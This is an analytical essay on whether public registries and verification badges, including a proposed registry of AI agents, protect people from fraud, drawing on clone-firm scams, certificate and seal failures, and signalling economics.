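In polls, most people say that licensing and regulation are important. ARPL's *Consumers Care About Professional Licensing* reports that 75 percent of 952 likely US voters in 2019 agreed that licensing was important for ensuring qualifications in certain industries. ARPL is a coalition that campaigns for professional licensing, and the statement is hard to disagree with. But Legal Futures' *More consumers than ever choosing unbundled services* (2025) reports a similar result from a British survey that year, in which 89 percent of consumers said it was important that a legal services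 provider was regulated, compared with 86 percent for reputation and 84 percent for price.

Part of the difference comes from how researchers ask. Someone who reads "regulated" on a list of factors will naturally call it important. The home-improvement customers had to think of their own reasons, and hardly any thought of licensing.

People may also want licensing so that they don't have to check providers themselves. Among the home-improvement customers, 53 percent supported licensing rules and 16 percent opposed them, though almost nobody had chosen a provider because of a licence. Skipping the check is reasonable if the authorities keep unqualified people out of the trade. It would be a mistake with a registry that accepts self-attestation, because nobody would have checked the entries.

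Even strict licensing may not deserve all this trust. Farronato and colleagues compared states and occupations and found that stricter requirements were associated with prices about 3 percent higher but no detectable improvement in customers' ratings. However, ratings would miss some benefits, because a homeowner can judge whether an electrician was punctual but not whether the wiring behind the wall is safe.

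### Ways to get more people to check

The simplest improvement is a better search page. Papers for a meeting of the Medical Board of California (2016) include advice to link directly from a board's home page to its doctor search, remove long drop-down menus, and let people start a new search without re-entering everything. These changes would help people who had already decided to check, but most people never visit the website.

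More people would see an AI agent's registry entry if a link to it appeared when they were deciding whether to deal with the agent. The link would have to come from the customer's phone, email program or bank rather than from the agent's message, because a fraudster could add a button to his own message that opened a fake registry with a reassuring entry.

Many people would probably ignore a registry's information about AI agents. US investors receive documents that explain the costs, risks and conflicts of interest of their investments. In a 2024 survey, 51 percent remembered receiving any, and only 11 percent said they read them in full, down from 19 percent in 2015.

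Asking people a direct question may work better than giving them a document or a link. The same survey covered trusted contacts, people a brokerage can call if it suspects someone is exploiting a client. About 42 percent of investors had named one, and 65 percent of those had done so while opening an account. Of the investors who had not named one, 81 percent didn't recall being asked, and 49 percent said they would be willing to. Naming a contact is easier than searching a register, but the figures suggest that many people take a precaution when asked at a convenient time.

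For the bank's customer, that time is just before she sends the money. Her bank could ask whether someone had told her to make the transfer and offer to check who sent the instruction. The prompt would appear whether the scammer had used a phone call, a text or an AI agent. The scammer could tell her to ignore it, so the bank might also need to delay the payment.

A registry could also display grades for agents or their providers, based on security or past complaints. On the home-services platform, star ratings influenced customers far more than the licence badge did, perhaps because they helped people rank the quotes. Grading would require an assessor, and it would help more with bad service than with impersonation, because if a fraudster copied the ID of a bank's real agent, the customer would see the bank's excellent grade.

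The law could also require professionals to disclose bad records themselves. Consumer Reports (2016) found that patients had difficulty finding out whether their doctor was on probation, that the search was slow, and that 82 percent of Americans wanted doctors to be required to tell them. This could work for doctors, because a medical board knows who they are and can punish them for not disclosing, but an imposter would not comply.

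No one seems to have properly measured how much any of these changes would increase lookups of professionals, so a government that plans to rely on one of them should test it first.

### Whether a few careful checkers protect everyone

Low lookup rates might not matter if the few people who check protect everyone else. An adviser who can't tell which clients will look him up has a reason to treat them all honestly. If he cheats one, clients who check will see the complaint on his record and go elsewhere, and eventually he might have to leave the business.

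*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) is a good test of this argument because the disciplinary records it covers were public. Egan, Matvos and Seru used BrokerCheck to follow about 1.2 million US advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted only complaints and cases that went against the adviser, such as customer disputes that ended in a settlement, final regulatory penalties and criminal convictions.

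About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and 27 percent of those had more than one offence. If misconduct were random, only about 2 percent would have been repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Clients could therefore have avoided a lot of misconduct by looking advisers up and rejecting those with a record, but enough clients used these advisers to keep many of them employed.

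The records did have some effect. About half of advisers lost or left their jobs after misconduct, compared with a normal turnover of 19 percent a year. But 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. Their new firms tended to pay nearly $15,000 a year less than the firms their former colleagues moved to, and to already employ more people with misconduct records.

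Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms attract careful clients with a clean reputation, while others tolerate misconduct and serve people who don't know that the records exist or how to read them. Misconduct was more common at firms with ordinary retail clients and in counties with more older people and fewer college graduates. The researchers call this evidence "not conclusive", and they didn't observe which clients had checked the records. If they are right, clients who check protect themselves but do little to protect anyone else.

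The study covers advisers who used their real names. People who check carefully may do more good against an imposter, because one report can expose the fake to everyone. Suppose a fake bank agent on a messaging platform writes to 100 people, and each has a 2 percent chance of checking and reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. If the platform removes the agent immediately, the people who have not yet replied are safe.

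This requires an easy way to report a fake and a platform that responds within minutes. It would fail if the fraudster wrote to each person from a new account, because each report would expose only one account.

### How many frauds lookups would stop

An illustrative calculation shows how much the checking rate matters. Take 1,000 frauds that would succeed without a registry, and give each of the four conditions for stopping a fraud a probability. A correct entry exists in 40 percent of cases, someone checks in 20 percent, the check reveals the mismatch in 80 percent, and someone acts on the result in 90 percent. The 20 percent is the share of US investors who have ever checked a financial professional, so it is generous, and the other figures are invented. The number of frauds stopped is

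1,000 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 57.6, or about 58.

The table varies the first two probabilities and keeps the other two at 80 and 90 percent:

| Case | Correct entry exists | Someone checks | Frauds stopped, out of 1,000 | Rise in the remaining frauds that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People check as often as investors have ever done | 40% | 20% | 58 | 6.1% |
| People check as often as home-improvement customers used a government website | 40% | 4% | 12 | 1.2% |
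| Software checks almost every time | 40% | 95% | 274 | 38% |
| Software checks, and twice as many firms have entries | 80% | 95% | 547 | 121% |

Automatic checks would stop nearly five times as many frauds as a 20 percent lookup rate would. Once software does the checking, the main limit is how many firms have correct entries, so spending money to enroll small banks and shops becomes worthwhile.

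The last column allows for false assurance. In the first case, 942 frauds still succeed. If the registry made people a little more trusting and successful frauds rose by 6.1 percent, the total would return to 1,000, cancelling the registry's benefit. More generally, if a registry stops a share p of frauds, an increase of p / (1 − p) in the rest cancels the benefit.

Nobody knows how large this effect would be, but a rise of a few percent is plausible. In the 2009 survey, people who had checked an adviser's background trusted financial professionals more than those who had not, though the survey can't show whether checking made them more trusting. Balasubramnian and colleagues see the higher trust as a benefit of background checks, and it may be one when the trust is deserved. But anyone who had looked up Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, would have found a registered broker-dealer.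 People who never search could also lower their guard because they have heard that agents must register.

Even the 58 is probably too high, because the calculation multiplies averages as if the four conditions were independent of one another and of who gets defrauded. One connection would raise the total, because people who check are more likely than most to act on what they find. But the calculation already assumes that 90 percent act, and raising this to 100 percent would increase the total only from 58 to 64.

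A much more important factor is that the people most at risk are probably the least likely to check. Suppose half the population is careful and checks 35 percent of the time, and the other half is trusting and checks 5 percent of the time. The average is still 20 percent. But if 800 of the 1,000 frauds target trusting people, someone checks in only 11 percent of cases, and lookups stop 32 frauds instead of 58. Time pressure lowers the rate further. The surveys asked about choosing a broker or a builder, which allows more time than scammers give their victims.

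Fraudsters would also adapt to the registry. They could pose as banks that had no entries, which would lower the chance of finding a correct entry to well below 40 percent. If checking became common, they could copy the details of agents that did have entries, as they already do with firms on financial registers. If copying cut the chance that a check reveals the mismatch from 80 to 40 percent, automatic checks would stop 137 frauds instead of 274.

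## Fraudsters who copy a registered firm's details

People who check a register can still lose their money, because a fraudster may have copied the entry they find. In June 2020 a British saver called Penny received a call from someone claiming to represent a firm named Maxagon Kapital. She checked the UK's official register of financial firms. The number the caller gave matched a genuine firm and no warning appeared, so she sent £50,000. According to loveMONEY's *Clone firm scam*, the caller had taken the identity of Maxagon Kapital AB, and a warning was published on 23 June, a few days after she paid.

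The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates about 35,500 firms, keeps this register. Almost all UK financial firms need its authorisation or registration, so the register's entry rules are much stricter than those of most proposed agent registries. A cloned firm is a fraud that uses the name, number or address of a genuinely registered firm. Strict entry rules don't stop this, because the fraudster never applies to join the register.

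### How a clone passes the check

According to the FCA, fraudsters usually copy an authorised firm's name, address or firm reference number, all of which anyone can read on the register, and supply their own phone number or email address. Some copy the firm's whole website and change only the phone number. Others send the victim to the genuine website but contact her by other means. The fraudster can then invite the victim to look the firm up, because its register entry is genuine.

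| What the saver checks | Genuine firm | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Name and reference number | Match | Match |
| Permission to sell the product | Yes | Yes, if he picked a suitable firm |
| Warning about a clone | Usually none | None until the FCA finds out |
| Phone number and email address | Match | Usually don't match |

Her search shows that an authorised firm with this name and number exists. She wanted to know whether the man on the phone works for it, but she can't tell from the entry, which would be accurate whether or not he did.

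A match is still some evidence that a caller is genuine, because it rules out fraudsters who made up a firm. Suppose, with invented figures, that of 100 callers who say they represent an authorised firm, 50 are genuine, 25 have made up a firm and 25 have cloned one. A search finds an entry for 75 of them, so a match raises the chance that the caller is genuine from 50 to 67 percent. If all 50 fraudsters used clones, a match would leave the chance at 50 percent. A saver who treats a match as proof is overconfident in both cases.

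loveMONEY's *Clone firm investment scams* found that cloners often give victims at least a few days to do research and provide a reference number to help. If a victim notices that the address differs from the one on the register, the cloners say they work in a newly opened office.

Even when a bank warns a customer, it can suggest the wrong check. Another saver, Mark, called Santander in June 2020 to transfer £30,000 for what he thought was a Lloyds bond. loveMONEY reports that the bank asked whether he was sure and whether he had checked the FCA register. He had checked it and found no warning, but nobody mentioned clone firms. It would have been better to ask whether he had called the firm on the number listed in the register.

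### What the figures leave out

There appears to be no current official figure for UK losses to cloned firms. Police figures in Report Fraud's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* put losses to all investment fraud in 2025 at £879.8 million, from 34,673 reports, but don't list cloned firms separately. *FCA Issues 23 Warnings in Single Week* gives an older total for cloned firms of more than £78 million in 2020, an average of £45,242 per victim.

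The FCA issued 2,329 warnings about unauthorised or potentially fraudulent firms and individuals in 2025, up from 2,240 in 2024, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025/26*. Professional Adviser's *FCA warns of Octopus Investments clone firm* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA warned about a clone of Octopus Investments that used a fake website and email address. EconoTimes' *U.K. FCA Issues 36 Warnings on Unauthorized and Clone Firms* reports 36 warnings in a week at the start of December.

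The FCA's *Financial promotions quarterly data 2024 Q4* seems to contain the latest official figure for the share of warnings that involve clones. Of the 584 warnings that quarter, 11 percent, or about 64, concerned clones, which is a rate of roughly 260 a year. The FCA issued 92 clone warnings in 2015 and 395 in 2020 up to 17 November. The lower recent rate doesn't show that cloning has declined since 2020, because the FCA can only warn about clones it knows of, and a single warning may concern one victim or hundreds.

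The 11 percent is fairly good news for registers because it suggests that a simple search would have exposed most of the firms the FCA warned about, which weren't using an authorised firm's identity. But *Cloning scams remain top fraud threat for prospective investors* (2026) reports that members of the Investment Association, a trade body for fund managers, reported 1,111 cloning cases in 2025, 67 percent of all the fraud they reported. They would naturally hear more about clones of themselves than about invented firms.

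The Association's members reported losses of £3.9 million from all types of fraud in 2025, down from £13.1 million. That is about £2,350 per case, compared with the police average of £25,612 per victim, partly because many of the reported cases are failed attempts. Financial Planning Today reports that about one in four succeeded in late 2024. The Association credits vigilance for the fall in losses, but its figures can't show how much of that vigilance involved the register. The Association also says its figures don't measure all UK investment fraud.

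AI may be increasing the number of victims of these frauds. Scams involving AI rose by almost 400 percent in a year, according to Investment Week's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026). Which?'s *Investment scams surge* describes a victim who saw a deepfake video of the politician Nigel Farage on YouTube and ended up dealing with a clone of a genuine UK firm.

### Imposters who copy BrokerCheck

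In the United States, fraudsters copy individual brokers' entries as well as firms'. They can use the details that BrokerCheck, FINRA's public lookup, provides for investors to build fake websites. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 20-30*, from August 2020, describes sites that used a real broker's name as the web address and displayed a supposed photograph of the broker and an employment history, including the past employers' registration numbers. Some fraudsters also forge BrokerCheck reports, according to FINRA's *Be Alert to Signs of Imposter Investment Scams*.

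The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the FBI warn that impersonators may encourage investors to research the professional whose identity they have stolen. The SEC's *Beware of Fraudsters Impersonating Investment Professionals and Firms* cites *SEC v. Onyeachonam*, in which the SEC alleges that the defendants built websites in real advisers' names and praised those advisers in YouTube comments from invented customers. Sometimes they allegedly used fake LinkedIn profiles or group chats to urge investors to look the advisers up. An investor who did so would have found that the adviser was real. The defendants then allegedly stole the bitcoin that investors sent to fund their accounts.

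American Banker's *West African bad actor impersonates financial advisors to steal millions* describes a group that combined true information about brokers with its own phone numbers, email addresses and links. The cybersecurity company DomainTools traced at least $1 million in stolen assets to the group. It also posed as FINRA and asked victims to upload identity documents, which it could use or sell.

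More detailed entries give fraudsters more to copy. The FBI has found criminals collecting names and registration numbers from public listings of advisers, according to ACA Group's *FBI Warns of Criminals Impersonating Advisers and Brokers*. But hiding the entries would probably be a mistake, because fraudsters could still take career histories from LinkedIn, as the group that DomainTools tracked did, and investors would lose access to disciplinary records.

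Firms must do much of the work of finding the fakes. FINRA (2026) advises them to set up automatic alerts for their own names and to register their trademarks, which strengthens their legal case for suspending an imposter site. A large brokerage can pay a company to monitor for fakes, but a two-person firm may learn about its clone only when a victim calls about missing money.

### Contact details, warnings and the Firm Checker

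A fraudster can copy everything in a firm's entry except the contact details, because he needs victims to reach him and not the real firm. The FCA's recommended check therefore ends by comparing the contact details a consumer was given with those on the register. The FCA advises consumers to call it if the register lists no contact details or the firm says they are out of date. It says they are unlikely to be out of date, since it updates the register every 24 hours on average. But the register also depends on firms reporting changes, and *Fraudsters used FCA register mistake to dupe investors* (Which?, 2020) describes fraudsters who exploited an out-of-date entry.

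A fraudster who calls an investor can spoof his number, making her phone display the real firm's number, so comparing it with the listed one isn't enough. She needs to hang up and dial the listed number herself. The SEC similarly tells investors to ignore the contact details they are given and use ones they have found independently.

Someone checking a firm also needs to be on the real register. The FCA advises people to check the web address for small changes. Fraudsters often impersonate the FCA too. FCA (2025) counted 4,465 reports of such impersonation in the first half of 2025, including 480 from people who had sent money.

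Warning lists help people who search after the FCA has discovered a clone, but Penny searched before then. The warnings also go out of date, because fraudsters can change their contact details. In its warning about a clone of the insurer Legal & General, the FCA lists more than a dozen email addresses and says the fraudsters may use others.

In January 2025 the FCA introduced the Firm Checker, a simpler search tool that shows whether a firm is authorised and has permission to provide a particular service. The FCA estimates that people have used it more than 1.9 million times. After an advertising campaign in January 2026, the estimated number of "consumers protected" rose from about 464 to 694 a week.

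This is the best available evidence that the tool works, but it is weak evidence about clones. The FCA's press release attributes the 694 to "firm warning messages", so the estimate probably depends on how many people saw a warning after searching. Some of them might never have invested anyway. Someone who looks up a newly cloned firm sees the genuine firm's details and no warning, so she is safe only if she then uses the listed phone number. Report Fraud calls the Firm Checker one of the most effective ways to avoid cloned firms but gives no figures.

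### An agent that quotes a genuine number

Suppose a bank customer knows how to use a public registry of AI agents. An agent contacts her in a chat app, says it is her bank's security assistant, and suggests that she look up its registry number, 20417. She finds an active entry that lists her bank as the responsible company and describes the agent's job as contacting customers about suspicious payments.

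These details are all true of the bank's agent. The fraudster could have copied the number from the registry, or from a message the bank once sent him as a customer. The registry entry helps someone only if she can link it to the agent she is dealing with, and the number can't establish that link because any agent can repeat it. Hadfield and colleagues compare an agent's identifier to a licence plate, but a number typed into a chat is more like a plate number read out over the phone.

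Questioning the agent won't help much either. It can repeat anything in the entry, and it may be able to describe her bank's procedures better than she can.

The registry could help by recording how each agent contacts people. If agent 20417 were listed as writing only inside the bank's own app, a message under its name in any other app would obviously not match the entry. The entry could also include a phone number that customers could call to have the bank's staff check whether one of its agents had just contacted them.

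However, the back of her card already has a safe number for her own bank, so she doesn't need the registry to find one. A listed number would be more useful when an agent claims to represent a company she has never dealt with, such as an investment firm or a debt collector.

A phone call is harder to check. The fraudster's agent speaks in a natural voice, possibly cloned from a real employee's, and reads out the registry number 20417. The fraudster has spoofed the bank's phone number, so the customer's phone displays the number listed in the registry. If she hesitates, the agent can offer to call back tomorrow so that she has time to check. A human gang would have to pay wages for the extra time, but an agent can wait for thousands of people at almost no cost. The customer can still protect herself by hanging up and calling the bank.

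### Where a signature can reach her

A digital signature can link a message to the agent's registry entry. If the registry listed a public key for agent 20417, the customer's phone could check each message against it, and a fraudster who quoted the number but lacked the bank's private key would fail the check. The signature would have to cover the recipient as well as the text, or the fraudster could forward her a genuine message that the bank had sent to another customer.

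This works only if the signature reaches software that she controls and that checks it:

| How the agent contacts her | Does a signature help? | What she can do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Email or chat app | Yes, if the app checks it against the registry | Contact the bank through its own app |
| Ordinary text message | Not unless the phone network or her phone adds a check | Call the number on her card |
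| Phone call | No, if all she gets is a voice reading out a number | Hang up and call the bank |
| Chat window on a website | Only if her browser checks it | Type in the bank's address herself |

Customers who check the registry can still be deceived in a chat window. A fraudster who controls the website can display a bank's genuine registry number beside a green tick and the words "signature verified". He could even add a button that opens the bank's entry in the real registry. The customer would find the bank's genuine agent listed there, but she would still be talking to the fraudster's agent.

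## Fraudsters who obtain a genuine badge

Signatures can expose an agent that copies a bank's registration, but they don't help when a fraudster registers an agent of his own. His entry is genuine, his signature matches it, and he can display any badge that comes with registration. What customers can learn from the badge depends on whether dishonest providers find it worth getting.

### The signalling condition

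The economist Michael Spence described the condition in a 1973 model of the job market, in which employers can't see how productive an applicant is but can see a qualification. Suppose they pay qualified workers 2 and everyone else 1, and that studying costs productive workers 0.75 and less productive workers 1.5. Only the productive workers will study, because the qualification raises pay by 1. Employers can then rely on it to identify productive workers, even if the course taught nothing useful.

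For a badge, let C be the cost of getting and keeping it, including any expected penalties, and let B be the extra money it brings in. The badge separates honest providers from dishonest ones if

C(honest) < B(honest) and C(dishonest) > B(dishonest).

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent's badge costs $200. It brings an honest provider $3,000 a year in extra business. It brings a fraudster $500 a day until the registry removes him after ten days, for a total of $5,000. Both will register, so users can't tell them apart by the badge. Raising the fee to $4,000 would make matters worse, because only the honest provider would drop out.

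A refundable deposit works better than a fee. If each provider had to deposit $10,000, the honest one would lose perhaps $500 a year in interest and still gain overall. If the fraudster had a 60 percent chance of losing his deposit, his expected cost would be $200 + 0.6 × $10,000 = $6,200, which is more than he could gain.

### The TRUSTe seal

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified their privacy practices. Microsoft and eBay had one, as did Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known for getting onto people's computers without their consent.

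*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that had the seal with sites that didn't, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It installed each site's programs on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

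Edelman applied these ratings to about half a million popular sites, and did the same for a stricter privacy seal, BBBOnLine:

| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, those with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy, which suggests that the difference wasn't only due to sealed sites having more features that could fail a test.

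TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year for its seal, but honest and dishonest sites both paid this fee, and little else deterred the dishonest ones. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. Its income came from the sites it certified, so it would have lost money by being stricter. TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first.

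TRUSTe's seal seems to have become less reliable over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4 percent of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had no ratings from the 1990s, so he assumed that sites had not changed. He thinks reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which worse sites then paid to use. The same could happen to an agent registry, so a good first year would be weak evidence that it will keep fraudsters out later.

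BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have handled complaints satisfactorily. Its members look better in the table, but three bad sites are too few for a statistically significant result, and among sites with downloads or forms the estimate was worse for members. The checks were slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

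Edelman's study has important limits. SiteAdvisor looked for problems such as spam and spyware, while TRUSTe certified privacy practices, so a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still get a bad rating. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. About 95 percent of the sealed sites were fine, and the study doesn't show whether anyone lost money by trusting the others. It also doesn't cover impersonation, since these sites mostly operated under their own names.

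### The second Stripe

Extended-validation certificates were supposed to establish who owned a website. An ordinary certificate shows only that its holder controls the domain. For an extended one, the issuer also checked that a legally registered company was behind the site, and browsers displayed the company's name next to the web address.

In late 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll founded a company in Kentucky named "Stripe, Inc". This was legal because each US state keeps its own company register, and the well-known payments company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware. Carroll then bought an extended-validation certificate from the issuer Comodo. Bramus (2018), in *Extended Validation Is Broken*, quotes him as saying that he spent $100 on the company and $77 on the certificate, and worked for less than an hour. The certificate arrived about 48 hours after he founded the company.

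The result was especially convincing in Apple's Safari browser. Willison points out in *Extended Validation is Broken* that Safari hid the web address and displayed "Stripe, Inc" in its place, so a fraudster would not have needed a look-alike domain.

Carroll hadn't lied to anyone. The certificate correctly stated that a company called Stripe, Inc owned the site, and visitors would have assumed for themselves that this was the payments company. An agent registry that checked only legal names would have the same weakness, because a fraudster could found a company with a name like a bank's, register its agent truthfully and pass every check.

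Issuers disagreed about what to do. Comodo CA (2018) revoked the certificate, then apologised after deciding that this had been a mistake because Carroll had not used it to deceive anyone. Rowley and Hollebeek write that their company, DigiCert, refused similar requests from two researchers who had met the formal requirements, because the real Stripe and Cloudflare were already its customers. Checking applicants against existing customers would probably stop many imposters, but a fraudster could apply to another issuer. It could also hurt an honest small company that shared a name with a large one.

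In 2018 Carroll also tested the data that issuers relied on. He told the business database Dun & Bradstreet that his Stripe had moved to an address in Ohio that didn't exist. He gave a second "Cloudflare, Inc", which he had also founded, an address one street number away from the real company's. The database accepted both addresses, according to *Concerns with Dun & Bradstreet as a QIIS* (Carroll, 2018). He ordered two more certificates from Comodo and passed the validation for Cloudflare, including a call to his own phone number. Before Comodo issued either certificate, the orders disappeared and Dun & Bradstreet banned his account. Somebody had noticed, but the formal checks had failed. A registry of agents that copies its facts from another database would be no more reliable than that database.

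### Whether anyone noticed the company name

The badge could help or harm people only if it affected what they did. In January 2019 Google hid the company name from 1 percent of the users of its Chrome browser and compared them with another 1 percent who could still see it. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web’s Identity Crisis*, measured how millions of people in each group behaved on sites with these certificates:

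| What users did | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a form, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Accepted an offer to fill in saved card details | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Started a download, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Opened the panel with information about the site, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Users may have opened the panel out of curiosity about the name, or by accident because the name was a bigger target to click. Among the 20 most popular sites with these certificates, one got clearly fewer visits per user when the name was hidden.

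The experiment measured behaviour, so Thompson and colleagues used a survey to find out what people noticed. They showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or HSBC. Some versions had the wrong country, such as Russia or Mexico, next to the company name, as might happen if someone founded a company of the same name there. At most 8 percent of American and 5 percent of British participants in any group noticed something odd about the country. People felt about equally comfortable logging in, regardless of the country shown.

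The Chrome users were visiting genuine sites that many of them already knew, so the experiment can't show whether the name would help someone who was already suspicious. But the results suggest that the name rarely made anyone suspicious. A badge like this is of little use to the bank being impersonated or to the fraudster, for whom it may not be worth even $177.

Browsers soon stopped displaying the name prominently. Apple removed it from Safari in 2018. In 2019 Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, announced that Chrome would move it to a panel that users open by clicking the lock icon. Firefox made the same change that October. One reason, according to Mozilla's *Improved Security and Privacy Indicators in Firefox 70* (2019), was that the badge worked only if people noticed when it was missing from a malicious site.

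Thompson and colleagues recommend full-page warnings when something is wrong. For agents, this would mean that the bank customer's phone interrupts her when an agent fails a check and shows no badge when one passes.

### A blue tick for $7.99

People did notice Twitter's blue tick. From 2009 it meant that Twitter had confirmed who was behind a prominent account. On 9 November 2022, Twitter began giving it to anyone who paid $7.99 a month. Imposters with blue ticks posed as Donald Trump, the basketball player LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly, among others, and Twitter paused the scheme after two days. Twitter resumed the scheme in December, but only for accounts that were at least 90 days old and had a verified phone number.

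The tick looked almost the same as before, and clicking on it still brought up the words "This account is verified". The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) examines what the company, now called X, did to justify those words. The Commission calculated from X's staffing figures that reviewers spent no more than 53 to 79 seconds on each account on average. It also cites a survey in which more than half the respondents wrongly believed that the tick still required proof of identity. X replied that the survey was small, American and conducted soon after the change, and that news coverage had told people what the tick now meant. These are fair criticisms, but some people clearly misunderstood the tick. For example, a customer of a travel booking service who complained on X about a missing refund ended up dealing with a fake company account that had a tick and tried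 to defraud them.

The fee is too low to discourage fraudsters from buying a badge. A year of ticks costs $95.88, so a fraudster who takes $100 from one victim has made a profit. A former Twitter employee told the Commission that charging for accounts raises the cost of some spam, since spammers need many accounts, but that $8 is trivial for a government running a manipulation campaign. Subscribers' replies also appear higher on the page, which gives a fraudster a larger audience.

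The Commission fined X €120 million for the tick and two unrelated breaches. *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (AFP, 2026) reports that X had changed the label from "verified" to "premium" by July 2026. X's appeal against the fine continues, and *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support the appeal. "Premium" is a more honest label because it implies only that the account's owner has paid. An agent registry could similarly label self-attested entries "details not checked" and avoid the word "trusted".

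### Registration as a money-services business

US law requires businesses that transfer money or exchange currencies, including many cryptocurrency exchanges, to register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Registration is free. It helps the government detect money laundering, but FinCEN does not assess whether a business treats its customers honestly.

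Investment scammers have used registration with FinCEN, a US Treasury bureau, as a mark of approval. They can describe a fake trading site as "registered with the US Treasury" and display its registration number. An investor who searches FinCEN's website then finds a genuine entry. FinCEN warns there that a listing is not a recommendation, a certification of legitimacy or an endorsement by any government agency, and that it does not verify the information businesses submit. But a scammer can send a victim a picture of the entry without this warning. Securities regulators have also warned that the registration does not permit a firm to sell investments.

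This is the closest existing parallel to registering agents by self-attestation, because the register is official, public and cheap to join. There seem to be no good figures on how many of the registered businesses are scams, or how much more money the scams make because they are registered.

### Changing the balance for agents

If the FTC allowed self-attestation under the US bill, a fraudster would need to fill in a form, make some promises and probably set up a shell company, which he could do for about as much as Carroll paid. Registration would let his agents use large platforms and let him tell victims that the agents were on a federal list of trusted agents, and he would probably recover the cost from his first victim.

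The table uses the earlier invented example, in which the badge costs $200 and earns a fraudster $500 a day. A further assumption is that an identity check would force him to spend another $1,500 to buy a stolen identity or pay someone to pose as the owner.

| Rules | Expected cost to the fraudster | Gain | Does he register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation, removal after ten days | $200 | $5,000 | Yes |
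| Identity check, removal after ten days | $1,700 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Self-attestation, removal after one day | $200 | $500 | Yes |
| Identity check, removal after one day | $1,700 | $500 | No |
| $10,000 deposit with a 10% chance of losing it, removal after ten days | $1,200 | $5,000 | Yes |
| $10,000 deposit with a 60% chance of losing it, removal after ten days | $6,200 | $5,000 | No |

In this example, neither an identity check nor fast removal is enough alone, but the two together are. How well a deposit deters fraud depends heavily on how often the registry catches fraudsters. If the other costs are F and the chance of losing the deposit is q, the deposit must exceed (B − F) / q. That is $8,000 when q is 60 percent, but when q is 10 percent it is $48,000, which few honest start-ups could spare.

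A surety bond would be easier for them to afford, because they would pay a guarantor only a small yearly premium. But a fraudster would also pay only the premium. The guarantor would compensate his victims and then could have no hope of recovering the money from him if he had disappeared. Surety bonds would therefore deter fraud mainly if guarantors, who have their own money at stake, investigated applicants and rejected suspicious ones. The bond would also have to be large to compensate victims properly, since $10,000 would not cover even one average loss to a cloned firm in Britain.

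The size of the deposit or bond should also depend on how much business the agents do. If one registration covered a thousand agents, as the US draft allows, a fraudster could spread the cost of registering over the victims of all of them. A hobbyist whose agent only compares prices could reasonably pay nothing.

Removal from the registry does little harm to a fraudster who can come back the next day under a new company name. In the example, he makes a profit of $4,800 every ten days, or about $175,000 a year if he registers a new company each time. Banning the company's owners from registering again could limit him to a single round. The registry would first have to check the owners' identities, and he could still pay other people to pose as owners. But he would have to find a new person each time, and any of them might report him.

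### A false statement to prosecute

Cheap registration may still deter some fraudsters, because prosecutors can charge them with lying when they register. Proving a fraud can require victims' testimony and tracing a long series of payments. Proving that someone gave a false name on a federal form is often much simpler, and the maximum sentence for a false statement to a federal agency is normally five years in prison. Under money-services registration, prosecutors can also charge people who stay off the list, because running a money-transmitting business without registering is a crime.

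Even a small risk of prison could cancel out what a fraudster gains from a badge. If he would pay $1 million to avoid a conviction, an extra 0.5 percent chance of one costs him $5,000, as much as the badge earned him in the example. In the discussion that followed the Dun & Bradstreet test, Dimitris Zacharopoulos told Carroll that some government registers accept whatever address a company gives them, partly because a company that lies could be prosecuted. The PKI Consortium (2019), a trade group for the certificate industry, likewise defended extended validation, arguing that verified identities help the police investigate phishing and take legal action.

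This argument is convincing for fraudsters who live in the country and can't easily hide behind someone else. It is much weaker for a gang abroad that registers under a stolen identity, because the police would start with the wrong person. Carroll reported that when he bought the Stripe certificate, only Dun & Bradstreet tried to verify his own identity, and it asked a few trivial questions.

Some registrations would also contain no provable lie. Carroll's company, for example, really was called Stripe. If a provider promised on the form to protect users' data, prosecutors could prove that it lied only by showing that it never meant to keep the promise. The form would be more useful to them if it asked for facts, such as who owns the company, which bank account receives its income, and whether any registry has ever removed another company with the same owners.

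## Registers enforced by phone networks

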